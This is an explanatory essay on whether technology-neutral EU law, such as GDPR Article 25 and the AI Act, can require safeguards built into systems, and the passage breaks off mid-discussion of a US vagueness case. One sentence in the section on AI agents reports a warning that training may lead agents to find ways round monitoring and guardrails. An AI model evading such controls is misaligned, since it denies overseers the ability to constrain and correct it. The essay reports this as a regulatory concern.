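# Can technology-neutral law require safeguards to be built into AI systems?

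## What is technology-neutral law, and what does it mean to build governance into a system?

Technology-neutral law sets duties without prescribing a particular technology. A limit on motorcycle noise is neutral because it applies to petrol and electric machines alike and lets the maker decide how to comply. A rule that every motorcycle must carry a particular silencer is technology-specific. European legislators have favoured neutral rules for digital matters since the early 2000s, including in two of their best-known laws. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the use of personal data and has applied since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) regulates AI systems mainly by the risk of the use they serve.

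Technology-neutral law lets companies choose how to meet their duties. A company that must protect people's data, for example, can change its software, or write a policy and train its staff. Advocates of "governance by design" want companies to change the software. Whether technology-neutral law can bring that about depends on what neutrality rules out and how much a neutral rule can still specify.

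### Three senses of neutrality

People who call for technology neutrality often mean different things by it, as Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*. One meaning is that law should regulate effects and leave the means alone. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes neutral regulation as governing activities and consequences, and specific regulation as governing technical implementations. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, equate this meaning with what engineers call a performance standard. For example, a radio regulator can cap the interference an operator may cause without requiring a particular mobile phone technology, such as GSM or UMTS. Under a design standard, the rule would specify which technology to use.

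Technology neutrality can also mean non-discrimination, the idea that the law should treat rival technologies alike. Maxwell and Bourreau split this into two parts: the same principles should apply whatever technology carries a service, and regulators should not use their rules to push a market towards the technology they prefer.

Neutrality can also be a way of drafting laws to survive technical change. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this as a trade-off, since legislation should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough for people to know what it requires.

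A rule can be neutral in one sense but not another. A duty to encrypt messages favours no supplier and could last for decades, but it prescribes a means. A noise limit that only electric motorcycles can meet regulates only effects, but it favours one technology. A company's objection that a compulsory safeguard breaches neutrality may therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other two. In *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) accept non-discrimination and durability as aims, but argue that neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific law alongside it, where a particular design threatens the substance of human rights.

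Almada, a legal scholar, argues in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (2024) that definitions of technology-neutral law share the idea of delegation. A legislature that writes a neutral rule gives someone else the power to decide what the rule contains.

### From telephone networks to AI

Technology neutrality entered EU law through telecommunications. Until 2002, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had separate rules, although the same services were beginning to run over all of them. *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) put them under one framework. Its preamble defines neutral regulation as that which "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology. Article 8 required member states to make their regulators take "the utmost account" of the desirability of neutral rules, which made neutrality a strong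 preference but not an absolute requirement. The preamble also allows proportionate steps to promote specific services, such as digital television.

In practice, regulators applied one test to every network but often reached different results for different technologies. Maxwell and Bourreau describe how the former telephone monopolies kept heavy obligations on their fixed lines, including duties to open their copper networks to rivals, while mobile operators were largely free of retail economic regulation. In 2009 EU legislators went further and made radio spectrum licences neutral except in limited cases. An operator with an old 2G licence could in theory run 4G on the same frequencies if the regulator agreed. But engineers still divide the spectrum into blocks with one or more technologies in mind. Under the neutral wording, technical choices had passed to the people who applied the law.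 The EU has since replaced the directive with a 2018 successor.

In data protection, the worry was evasion more than competition. Under the GDPR's preamble, protection "should not depend on the techniques used", to prevent circumvention (GDPR.eu, *Recital 15 Technology neutrality*). The GDPR therefore covers both automated processing and paper files kept in a structured filing system. The 2025 paper on task-specific and general-purpose AI describes the same danger for AI, where companies have reason to design systems that fall just outside a rule tied to a specific technology.

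The European Commission applied the principle to AI in 2021, when it proposed an AI Act with a definition of AI meant to be as neutral and future-proof as possible. Duties would depend on what a system was for. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, did not fit this plan well because they have no single use. Legislators added separate duties for them, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. France, Germany and Italy had objected that a two-tier scheme would breach neutrality. They had a point, since the threshold depends on how developers make a model. Most of the Act's other duties still depend on how a system is used.

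### Safeguards in the software and safeguards in the rulebook

An architectural safeguard is a protection built into a system, such as a default setting, an access limit, a log or a stop control, that works without anyone choosing to follow a policy. An organisational measure, such as training, an audit or a written policy, depends on people and procedures. For example, a hospital rule against nurses opening the records of patients on other wards is an organisational measure, while software that blocks access to those records, even when a nurse forgets the rule, is an architectural safeguard. Both are governance, meaning arrangements that control what happens with the system.

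*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that people can bypass, forget or wear down a safeguard added afterwards as a procedure, whereas a built-in safeguard holds as long as the act has to pass through it. That condition is important. The hospital's access limit, for example, does not stop a technician who copies the underlying database, because the copying does not pass through the limit.

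The case is stronger for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act directly on other systems, for instance by making payments. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that the company must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. They also warn that training may lead agents to find ways round monitoring and guardrails, so technical limits are not a guarantee either.

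Some legal duties cannot be built into a system. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, describes a two-stage process in which the law binds the designer and the finished system then constrains its users. This works when the designer can express the legal requirement in code. Almada's counter-example is a duty on a social media platform to remove hate speech automatically. Whether a post is unlawful may depend on whether it was a joke or a protest, and on what a society finds acceptable at the time. A filter will misjudge some posts, and one that is accurate today may be out of date in ten years.

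### One rule at four levels of specificity

Rules differ in how closely they specify a system's design. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for its customers, and a legislator wants to limit how long the bank keeps the conversations. The legislator could write the rule at any of four levels of specificity.

| Level | Wording of the rule | What the bank still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Keep conversations no longer than needed | The period, the method, and whether staff or software do the deleting |
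| Function | The system must be able to delete conversations automatically | The period and the method |
| Technique | Delete conversations by destroying the key that encrypts them | The period |
| Parameter | Delete conversations after 30 days | The method, and whether staff or software do the deleting |

The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets an outcome by forbidding the bank to keep data that identify people for longer than the purpose requires. The bank has to work out how long that is, perhaps a few days to answer a query or much longer if it expects complaints. It could then have a clerk clear the archive every month. Under the function wording, a clerk would not be enough, and engineers would have to build something that deletes the data automatically.

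The technique in the table is real and is often called cryptographic erasure. The system encrypts each conversation with a separate key and later destroys the key, so that nobody can read the text. If researchers break the cipher or find a better method, the law still requires the old method until legislators amend it. European policymakers made this kind of choice in the 1990s, when they imposed the GSM standard so that mobile phones would work across borders.

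The 30-day rule is the easiest to check and the closest to code. Almada observes that legal rules of the form "if this, then that" resemble conditional logic in programming languages, and "if a conversation is 30 days old, delete it" is about as simple as such rules get. But the clerk can also comply with it by checking dates on a calendar.

How exact a rule is and whether it requires a change to a system's design are separate matters. The most exact rule in the table doesn't require the bank to change its software, while the function rule does, even though it contains no number and names no method. A legislator who wants both an exact rule and a built-in safeguard can require the system to delete data automatically after 30 days.

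Under the function wording, however, a chatbot with an automatic deletion feature complies even if the bank leaves the feature switched off. For the rule to create an architectural safeguard, the legislator must also require the feature to be on unless someone deliberately turns it off. The GDPR's phrase "data protection by default" concerns this problem.

### Neutral about technique, strict about function

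The AI Act contains a clear example of a compulsory function. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists as needing design requirements before sale, must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A policy that tells staff to write down what the system did cannot satisfy this requirement. The provision does not specify a log format, database or software. Its most detailed rules cover systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and even these specify only what the log must contain: when each use began and ended, the reference database searched, the input that produced a match, and which people verified the result.

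Someone who holds strictly to the first sense of neutrality could say that a logging requirement is not neutral, because a log is itself a means, and the effect the legislator cares about is that people can trace what the system did. Under the 2002 definition the requirement is neutral, because logging is not a type of technology and the rule favours no supplier or kind of model. The 2002 definition is more useful here, but a rule that requires a function can still exclude some technologies. For example, a duty to give the exact reasons for each decision could shut out most of today's large neural networks without mentioning them.

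A newer provision gives companies more choice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as any system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result if "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards are missing. The preamble lists measures a company could use, including refusal training, content filters and output controls. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art, meaning the best currently available, and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company can therefore choose both what a safeguard does and how it works, but a written policy alone is not enough. The prohibitions have applied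 since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Who owes these duties, and to whom

The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, and a producer makes the product that the controller or processor uses. With the chatbot, the bank is the controller, the firm that hosts the conversations for the bank is a processor, and the company that wrote the software is the producer. Each EU country has at least one independent data protection authority, which investigates complaints and can impose fines. It can also issue a corrective order, a binding instruction to change a practice or a system.

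The AI Act divides the work differently. The provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and must ensure that a high-risk system meets the design requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*. The deployer uses the system, and its duties are mostly organisational. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a risk. Reed and colleagues note that the AI industry tends to call these two roles "developer" and "user", and keeps "deployer" for firms in between that adapt a model. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share the supervision.

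Logging depends on both the provider and the deployer. The provider must build logging into the system, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the bank used its chatbot to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the AI Act would set a minimum period for keeping those logs and the GDPR would set a maximum.

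The GDPR therefore puts the duty to build in safeguards on the controller, who often buys the software ready-made, while the AI Act puts it on the company that makes the system. Article 25 of the GDPR has bound controllers since May 2018. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product already under EU safety law.

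## What does the duty of data protection by design require?

Article 25 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places two duties on the controller. It must build data protection into the way it handles personal data ("by design"). It must also ensure that its systems use only the data each purpose needs unless someone changes the settings ("by default"). The article also lets an approved certificate count as evidence of compliance.

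The duty of data protection by design requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the GDPR's principles into effect. These principles include data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose requires, and storage limitation, which limited how long the bank could keep its chatbot conversations. The controller must take these measures both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing. To judge what is appropriate, it weighs the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people.

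An example from the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*, adopted in final form in October 2020, shows how these elements work. The Guidelines do not bind courts, but the EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR. In the example, an online bookshop's checkout form refuses an order unless the customer enters a date of birth and a phone number, though the shop needs neither to sell a book. To extend the example, suppose the shop bought the checkout software ready-made, with both fields already required.

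### How a security measure became a general duty

The idea is older than the GDPR. Recital 46 in the preamble to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, called for technical and organisational measures both when a system was designed and when it was used. The measures had to take account of the state of the art and the cost in relation to the risks, so much of Article 25's vocabulary dates from 1995. But the recital was only about security, as *Data protection by design and by default* (Rijo, 2026) points out. A shop that kept its customers' birth dates in a secure database would have satisfied the recital, even if it had no reason to hold the dates.

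Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, called her broader idea privacy by design. Its seven voluntary principles include making privacy the default setting and part of a system's design. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The eData Guide to GDPR*, traces Article 25 to a later recommendation to consider data protection "already at the planning stage" of information systems.

Article 25 of the GDPR made data protection by design a legal duty, backed by fines, and extended it from security to all the GDPR's principles. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) describes the duty as a requirement to integrate core data protection principles into the design and development of systems.

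### What makes a measure appropriate

Article 25 names only one technique, pseudonymisation, and only as an example. Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key somewhere else. The EDPB says the article "does not require the implementation of any specific technical and organizational measures". In terms of the four levels of specificity, the design duty therefore sets an outcome.

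The phrase "technical and organisational" also leaves open how much the software must do. The bookshop could change the form so that customers can leave the phone number and birth date blank, or it could keep the form and have an employee delete the birth dates every Friday. The design paragraph doesn't rule out organisational measures like the second option, but this one would probably fail. The measure has to put data minimisation into effect, and the shop would still be collecting data it did not need. A routine may be enough for other principles. For example, a shop with forty orders a month could check by hand that its address records are accurate. In practice, the design duty leads to an architectural safeguard only where the controller cannot show that a procedure would work.

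The four factors decide how far the controller must go.

The EDPB treats the **state of the art** as a moving standard. If the bookshop stores its customers' card numbers itself, that may have been normal practice when it started, but the practice would be harder to defend once payment firms offer to handle the card and send the shop a code that is useless to a thief. The duty becomes stricter without any change to the law, which is the durability supporters of neutral drafting want.

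A small shop does not have to buy the same safeguards as a large retailer, because the EDPB accepts cost as a factor in choosing a measure. But it does not accept cost as a reason for having no measure at all. Making two fields optional costs almost nothing, so the bookshop cannot object to that on grounds of cost. If a proposed measure meant replacing its entire sales system, it could argue for a cheaper one that achieves the same result.

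**Nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.** Orders for books about cancer, debt or religious conversion can reveal a lot about a customer, so a shop that sells such books should be more careful with its order history than a shop that sells stationery, even if both run the same software.

**Risk.** The controller considers how likely and how serious any harm to the customers' rights and freedoms would be. The shop's own losses do not count here. A leaked list of names, addresses and birth dates could help a fraudster pass an identity check, which is another reason not to collect the birth dates.

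The GDPR gives no formula for combining these factors. Two shops with the same software could reach different answers and both comply.

### Buying software counts as designing

The duty begins when the controller determines the means of processing, before any customer enters data. For a company that writes its own software, this is the design stage. For other controllers, the EDPB includes "the time of procuring and implementing data processing software, hardware, and services" (quoted in Rijo). The bookshop therefore made a design decision when it chose its checkout software, and it should have checked the form before making the purchase.

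The duty lasts as long as the processing does and covers legacy systems, so a checkout installed in 2015, three years before the GDPR applied, is not exempt. Without this continuing duty, a shop could rely indefinitely on a choice that was reasonable at the time of purchase, even as the state of the art advanced.

Checking early is usually cheaper. If a shop finds out after five years that its database cannot delete an individual customer's records, fixing it may be expensive. The EDPB's position on cost suggests that the shop would still have to act, although the expense could affect which solution it has to choose.

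### The controller has to show that its choice works

The EDPB puts effectiveness "at the heart of the concept" of data protection by design. The controller can choose any measure but must be able to demonstrate that it is effective, as the summary in datepersonale.md's *Guidelines on Data Protection by Design & Default* also stresses. The Guidelines suggest doing this with key performance indicators, such as a fall in complaints, or with a documented rationale.

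These kinds of evidence differ a lot in quality. The bookshop could count how many new customer records contain a date of birth, which should be none except where customers chose to give one. This count measures what the duty is supposed to achieve. Complaints are poorer evidence, because customers rarely know what a shop keeps about them, and a shop that holds a lot of unnecessary data may receive none. A documented rationale records why the shop expected its measure to work, but even an honest and careful rationale can be wrong about what the software does. The Guidelines still accept it, so a controller can meet part of a duty about how its systems work by writing a document.

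Still, the burden of proof helps the regulator. An authority investigating the bookshop can ask why the form demands a phone number without having to identify a better form, and the shop needs an answer.

### Four kinds of default

The default duty is closer to something an engineer could work from. It covers the amount of data collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility. The shop's system might look like this before and after a correction:

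| What the default limits | The system as the shop bought it | A default that fits Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Date of birth and phone number are compulsory | The form requires only what payment and delivery need, so an e-book order needs no postal address |
| Extent | Every order feeds an advertising profile | The system uses order data only to fulfil the order |
| Storage | Records stay until someone deletes them | The system deletes or anonymises records once the shop no longer needs them |
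| Accessibility | Wish lists are public under the customer's name | Wish lists are private until the customer publishes them |

The compulsory fields are the EDPB's example, and the storage default follows its rule that data "shall by default be deleted or anonymized" once they are no longer needed. Rijo applies the limit on extent to advertising. He also concludes that companies should set retention schedules in the system rather than in a policy document.

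That conclusion seems right, and it makes the default duty the part of Article 25 that comes closest to requiring architectural safeguards. A default is a property of the system, so an employee who deletes birth dates every Friday has not changed the default, which is still to collect them. Unlike the design paragraph, the default paragraph doesn't list factors such as cost and the state of the art. The measures must still be "appropriate", which leaves some room for argument, but the bookshop would find it harder to argue here that a safeguard costs too much.

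Customers can still choose something other than the default, such as entering a phone number to get a text message when the parcel arrives. How the shop asks therefore matters, since a strict default does little to protect them if the next screen has a huge "accept all" button. In an EDPB example, a search engine asking for consent to targeted advertising should offer "two equally visible choices". The EDPB regards dark patterns, interfaces that steer people towards the option the company prefers, as contrary to the spirit of Article 25.

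A bigger weakness is that Article 25 controls a company's settings much better than its purposes, which the controller chooses. The default is limited to data necessary for each specific purpose, so if the bookshop starts a birthday discount, the date of birth becomes necessary for the discount. Other GDPR rules restrict this by requiring a legal basis for every purpose, including any reuse of order data. A birthday club that customers join separately would probably be lawful, but a compulsory birth date at checkout would still breach the default duty, because the sale does not depend on it.

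### The company that wrote the form

Article 25 binds only the bookshop, as controller, even though the shop did not write the form. The firm that hosts its customer database is a processor, and the EDPB holds the controller responsible for what its processors and their subcontractors do. The company that sold the checkout software is a producer, and the GDPR gives it no design duty of its own if it never decides how to use the customers' data. Recital 78 says producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, but a producer that ignores this faces no penalty. If the company also collects the shop's customer data for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use and Article 25 applies to it.

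The duty falls on the controller because the controller knows what the data are for, and the producer often doesn't. A wine merchant using the same checkout software, for example, may have good grounds to ask about age. Controllers can also put pressure on producers, who would have to improve software with bad defaults if enough customers refused it.

A bank or a ministry can influence manufacturers by writing data protection into its purchasing terms, but a bookshop usually chooses from a few standard packages and accepts the contract as it is. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) argues in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a set of proposed amendments, that manufacturers often take the key decisions about architecture, functions and default settings, while controllers can apply Article 25 only within the limits of the product. The AI Act avoids much of this problem for high-risk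 systems by placing obligations on the provider.

### Attempts to bind producers

The legislative documents support a weaker claim than Rijo's, who wrote in November 2026 that EU legislators were trying to close the producer gap. The relevant package is the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its AI part has already amended the AI Act, but the part that would amend the GDPR is still pending. The Commission did not propose any change to Article 25.

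The clearest proposal to bind producers comes from vzbv, which published its amendments in April 2026. Manufacturers would have to design their products so that controllers and processors can comply "without having to make disproportionate modifications". They would also have to supply the information that controllers and processors need for their records and for reporting data breaches. People who suffer damage could sue the manufacturer as well as the controller, and the controller could also claim against the manufacturer. The amendments mirror a proposal by Germany's data protection authorities, which described the gap in a 2019 report on their experience with the GDPR.

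This would help the bookshop if its software offered no way to remove the compulsory fields, but much less if the shop could switch them off in a menu that nobody had opened. Changing a setting is hardly a disproportionate modification, so a producer could arguably meet this wording while shipping software with bad defaults. vzbv expects its amendments to make privacy-friendly defaults the standard, but a rule requiring products to be sold with them would do this more directly. The proposal also relies on claims for damages and does not add manufacturers to the GDPR's article on fines. A separate vzbv amendment would add children to Article 25 itself, so that default settings take account of their vulnerability.

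The member states considered a different extension. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would make Article 25 bind "the controller and the processor". The firm hosting the bookshop's database would have a design duty of its own, but the company that sold the software still would not.

The draft would make two smaller changes to the design duty. First, controllers and processors would have to pay particular regard to EU-wide lists of the kinds of processing that do and do not need a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks. This would make the risk factor more definite. Second, the draft moves the words "in an effective manner", so that controllers and processors would have to implement the *measures* effectively, whereas the measures must now be designed to implement the *principles* effectively.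 This may only be tidying, but a company could argue that it complies by carefully installing a weak measure, which would undercut the EDPB's emphasis on results.

The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the June wording may have changed by then. White's summary of the position in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 25 or producers. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany complained, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the impact of the changes to the cookie rules.

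Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (June 2026) does not list data protection by design among its priorities, which include data sharing, open data, trade secrets and cloud switching. It does defend a built-in safeguard in another law, the Data Act. Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and the Act requires those that execute data-sharing agreements to have a safe way to be stopped or interrupted. The Commission wants to delete this rule, partly because a stop mechanism may be incompatible with blockchains whose records cannot be altered. Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, would keep it, arguing that such contracts may no longer be secure and controllable without it.

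Parliament's main draft report followed on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). It would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some of the measures meant to ease GDPR compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Parliament's amendments are therefore the most likely remaining route for a duty on producers.

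## Is an open-ended design duty too vague to bind anyone?

If Article 25 covered producers, they would face the same open wording that controllers face now. The article requires "appropriate" measures and leaves each company to work out which ones those are. Some legal scholars think wording this loose cannot bind anyone in practice. Others think a duty that covers both a bookshop's checkout and a hospital's patient records has to be worded loosely. Article 25 is clear enough for a regulator to condemn a bad design, but it is much less help to a developer judging in advance whether a reasonable design is good enough.

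### Does Article 25 have any content of its own?

Ari Waldman, an American legal scholar, makes the harshest criticism in *Data Protection by Design? A Critique of Article 25 of the GDPR* (2020), excerpted at length on the law blog barnoldlaw (2021). He calls the design paragraph "hopelessly vague". He points out that scholars have never agreed on what privacy by design means, though most commentators assume that the paragraph made it law. In his view, legislators could have adopted one version, blended several or developed their own, but instead chose words so general that they mean almost nothing.

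Waldman tests this with the methods EU judges use to interpret a law, such as examining its wording, context and earlier cases. He finds that the paragraph has force only if judges read it teleologically, choosing the interpretation that best serves the GDPR's ultimate purpose. The EU's Court of Justice would then have to supply the content that legislators left out.

Waldman is probably right that Article 25 does not enact Cavoukian's seven principles or any other single version of privacy by design. But it can still have content, because it refers to the GDPR's own principles. In *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) report a similar reply from other scholars, who say that Article 25 requires companies to implement "already existing obligations". The bookshop can see from the principle of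 data minimisation that it should not demand a date of birth, without needing a theory of privacy by design.

But if Article 25 takes its content from the GDPR's other articles, it may add nothing to them. A shop that collects birth dates it does not need, for example, already breaches the minimisation principle in Article 5. This overlap is the best argument for Waldman's description of Article 25 as "a catch-all provision that has no identity of its own".

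Article 25 can let regulators act earlier. It applies from the moment the shop chooses its software, so a regulator could object to the form before any customer has filled it in. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that some regulators apply Article 25 even before the planned processing has begun, while others hesitate to find a breach if the incident was isolated or if the company has not yet violated any Article 5 principle. Where regulators take the narrower view, Article 25 adds little to Article 5.

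Michelakaki and Barros Vale identified more than 150 decisions from before March 2023 in which regulators mentioned Article 25, so regulators clearly do not think the duty is meaningless. But a regulator can enforce a vague rule, and we cannot tell from the number of decisions whether the companies could have predicted them.

### Should the law require particular technologies?

In *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)* (2020), Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good want Article 25 to demand more from engineers. They say it could currently lead either to new system architectures or to "business as usual in the form of procedural solutions".

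An earlier abstract, *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it*, traces part of the problem to a tension within the GDPR. Some GDPR principles give people rights over data that a company already holds. Engineers call the tools that support these rights, such as consent screens and download buttons, soft privacy. Data minimisation calls for hard privacy, which keeps the data from reaching the company, often through cryptography. Article 25 offers very little guidance on which kind to build.

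Rubinstein and Good would require controllers to use "mature" hard privacy-enhancing technologies for data minimisation. They also propose more modest steps, such as using these technologies in public sector projects, publishing design guidance, and relying more on rewards than on punishment.

The wine merchant needs to know that a customer is an adult. With a suitable digital credential, the customer can prove this without revealing a date of birth. Today the merchant can ask for the date anyway and argue that this is appropriate. Under the main proposal, Rubinstein and Good's rule, the merchant would have to accept the credential once the technology was mature, and a regulator could easily check whether the merchant did.

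The proposal is attractive for cases like this one. Companies that profit from data have little reason to adopt technology that keeps it from them, so a vague duty is unlikely to be enough. But someone would have to decide when a technology is mature, and without an official list, companies could argue about that as much as they now argue about the state of the art.

The proposal also wouldn't help with much of what Article 25 covers. Hiding data from a company does not make its records accurate or its decisions fair. The EDPB therefore treats these technologies as one means of compliance, which may not be sufficient. The bookshop doesn't need cryptography, because it can remove two fields from a form. Encrypting the birth dates instead would protect data that it should never have collected.

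A better starting point for the bookshop is the design strategies proposed by the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, whom Michelakaki and Barros Vale quote. They "translate vague legal norms in concrete design requirements" before engineers choose a technology. One is to minimise data, which leads directly to the two fields. Another is to separate data, so the shop might store delivery addresses apart from the titles people ordered.

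### Can software apply data protection law?

Koops and Leenes (2014) criticised the draft GDPR for almost the opposite reason in *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded*. They examined the most literal reading of the design duty, in which software itself enforces data protection rules, and concluded that this would not work. They thought encouraging the right mindset among the people who build and run systems would be more productive.

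Much of data protection law supports this conclusion. For example, a company may use personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh them. Whether they do depends on context, as judgments about hate speech do, so no program can settle the question in general. A more precisely worded Article 25 would not solve this, since the vagueness is in the rules the system would have to apply.

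But many safeguards don't require the software to make a legal judgement. Someone at the bookshop can decide once that selling a novel does not require a date of birth. The developer then removes the field, and the software applies that decision to every order. The right mindset matters when the shop makes the decision, but the safeguard doesn't depend on it afterwards. The shop would have to review the decision if it started selling wine.

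### The case for open wording

Few scholars defend the wording of Article 25 without reservation. Hildebrandt and Tielemans would accept an open-ended, technology-neutral duty as the general rule, but they want technology-specific law to back it up.

Bygrave supports the aim of building privacy into systems but expects flaws in Article 25 to limit its influence on developers. He criticises it for giving companies too little incentive to hardwire privacy, being unclear about methods and failing to address engineers directly. These are serious objections to how well the article works, but a badly communicated duty can still be binding.

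Dewitte (2023) argues in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* that the history of the idea gives Article 25 a clearer purpose than Waldman allows. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum worked on anonymous messages and untraceable payments. Later researchers argued that security should also protect users against the system owner's design choices. Article 25 went beyond the 1995 recital by adopting this idea.

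Dewitte's history is less useful for choosing a measure. The engineers' work included cryptography, design principles and ways of assessing risk, and he warns against reducing data protection by design to any one of these. He also accepts that the GDPR is "light on details" about what controllers must do.

The strongest general argument for open wording comes from the economics of law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by whether their content is settled before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance how fast people may drive, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a judge decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it means. Rules therefore suit common, similar situations, and standards suit rare or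 varied ones.

Suppose a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard, *n* organisations face the question it would settle, and the rule saves each of them *s* in advice and disputes. The rule is worth writing if *n* × *s* is greater than *R*. With invented figures, a rule on checkout forms that costs an extra €300,000 and saves each of 10,000 shops €200 is worth writing, because the total saving is €2 million. A rule for an unusual records system used by only three hospitals is not worth the same extra cost if it saves each of them €5,000, because the total saving is only €15,000.

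Article 25 covers both the shops and the hospitals, so Kaplow's argument supports combining an open-ended duty with precise rules for the common cases, rather than relying on the open-ended duty alone.

Kaplow also explains how a standard can become more precise over time. Once a judge has ruled that 90 miles an hour is excessive on a certain road, later drivers know more about what the law requires there. Article 25 could develop in the same way, but only if regulators explain what would have been acceptable. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that most are reluctant to do so. Companies then learn that a particular design failed, but not which design would have passed. This seems to me a bigger problem than the wording, because regulators could fix it without changing the law.

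### The Finnish school and the outdated algorithm

Finland's data protection authority faulted a school for relying on MD5, an outdated hash function. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. After MD5 was published in 1992, developers came to use it widely, for example to avoid storing passwords in readable form. In 2004 researchers showed how to produce two different inputs with the same output. MD5 is also so fast that an attacker with a modern graphics card can test billions of possible passwords a second against a stolen list.

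If the 1995 Directive had required MD5, a respectable choice at the time, a school that used it could have cited the law as its defence until legislators changed the text, however weak the algorithm had become. Such changes can take years, and the GDPR took more than four to get from proposal to adoption. Under a state-of-the-art clause, the school had no such defence, and the authority could act without waiting for an amendment.

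This was an easy case, however, because specialists had been warning against MD5 for years. Other schools can learn from the decision that MD5 is not enough, but developers also need to know what is. A developer who has to store passwords could use SHA-256, a newer hash function without MD5's known flaw, but it is fast, which helps an attacker guess passwords. Most security specialists would recommend a deliberately slow function, such as bcrypt or Argon2, but Article 25 doesn't mention any of these, and the developer must also consider cost and risk. A club with fifty members might reasonably wonder whether it has to do as much as a hospital.

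Until a regulator decides what the duty requires, a cautious developer may spend more than necessary, while a less cautious one may choose the cheapest option and risk having to pay for a redesign. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that changing an existing product can be costly, and they expect unclear wording to cause inconsistent practice and confusion, particularly among smaller businesses.

This is less unfair if the regulator starts with a corrective order, because the company then learns what was wrong and can fix it before any penalty. If the regulator starts with a fine, the company is penalized before it learns what was wrong. An open-ended duty is therefore easier to justify when regulators use orders first in doubtful cases and keep fines for designs that were clearly inadequate.

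### When a court can strike down a vague law

In the United States, a law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech.

This test has been applied to a design law, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The legislature passed the Act unanimously and modelled it on a British code. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, and requires protections such as strict privacy settings. Penalties are up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting a million children could in theory cost $2.5 billion. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took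 effect.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered two phrases that a California Act had not defined. The Act banned uses of a child's data that a business had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California gave examples such as using data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges thought these were extreme cases and that the difficult questions concerned "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The ban also referred to "a child", so a service with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of any one of them.

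California argued that businesses were protected because they were liable only for harm they knew or had reason to know about. The judges disagreed, because a business can know all the facts about its service and still not know which effects count as detrimental.

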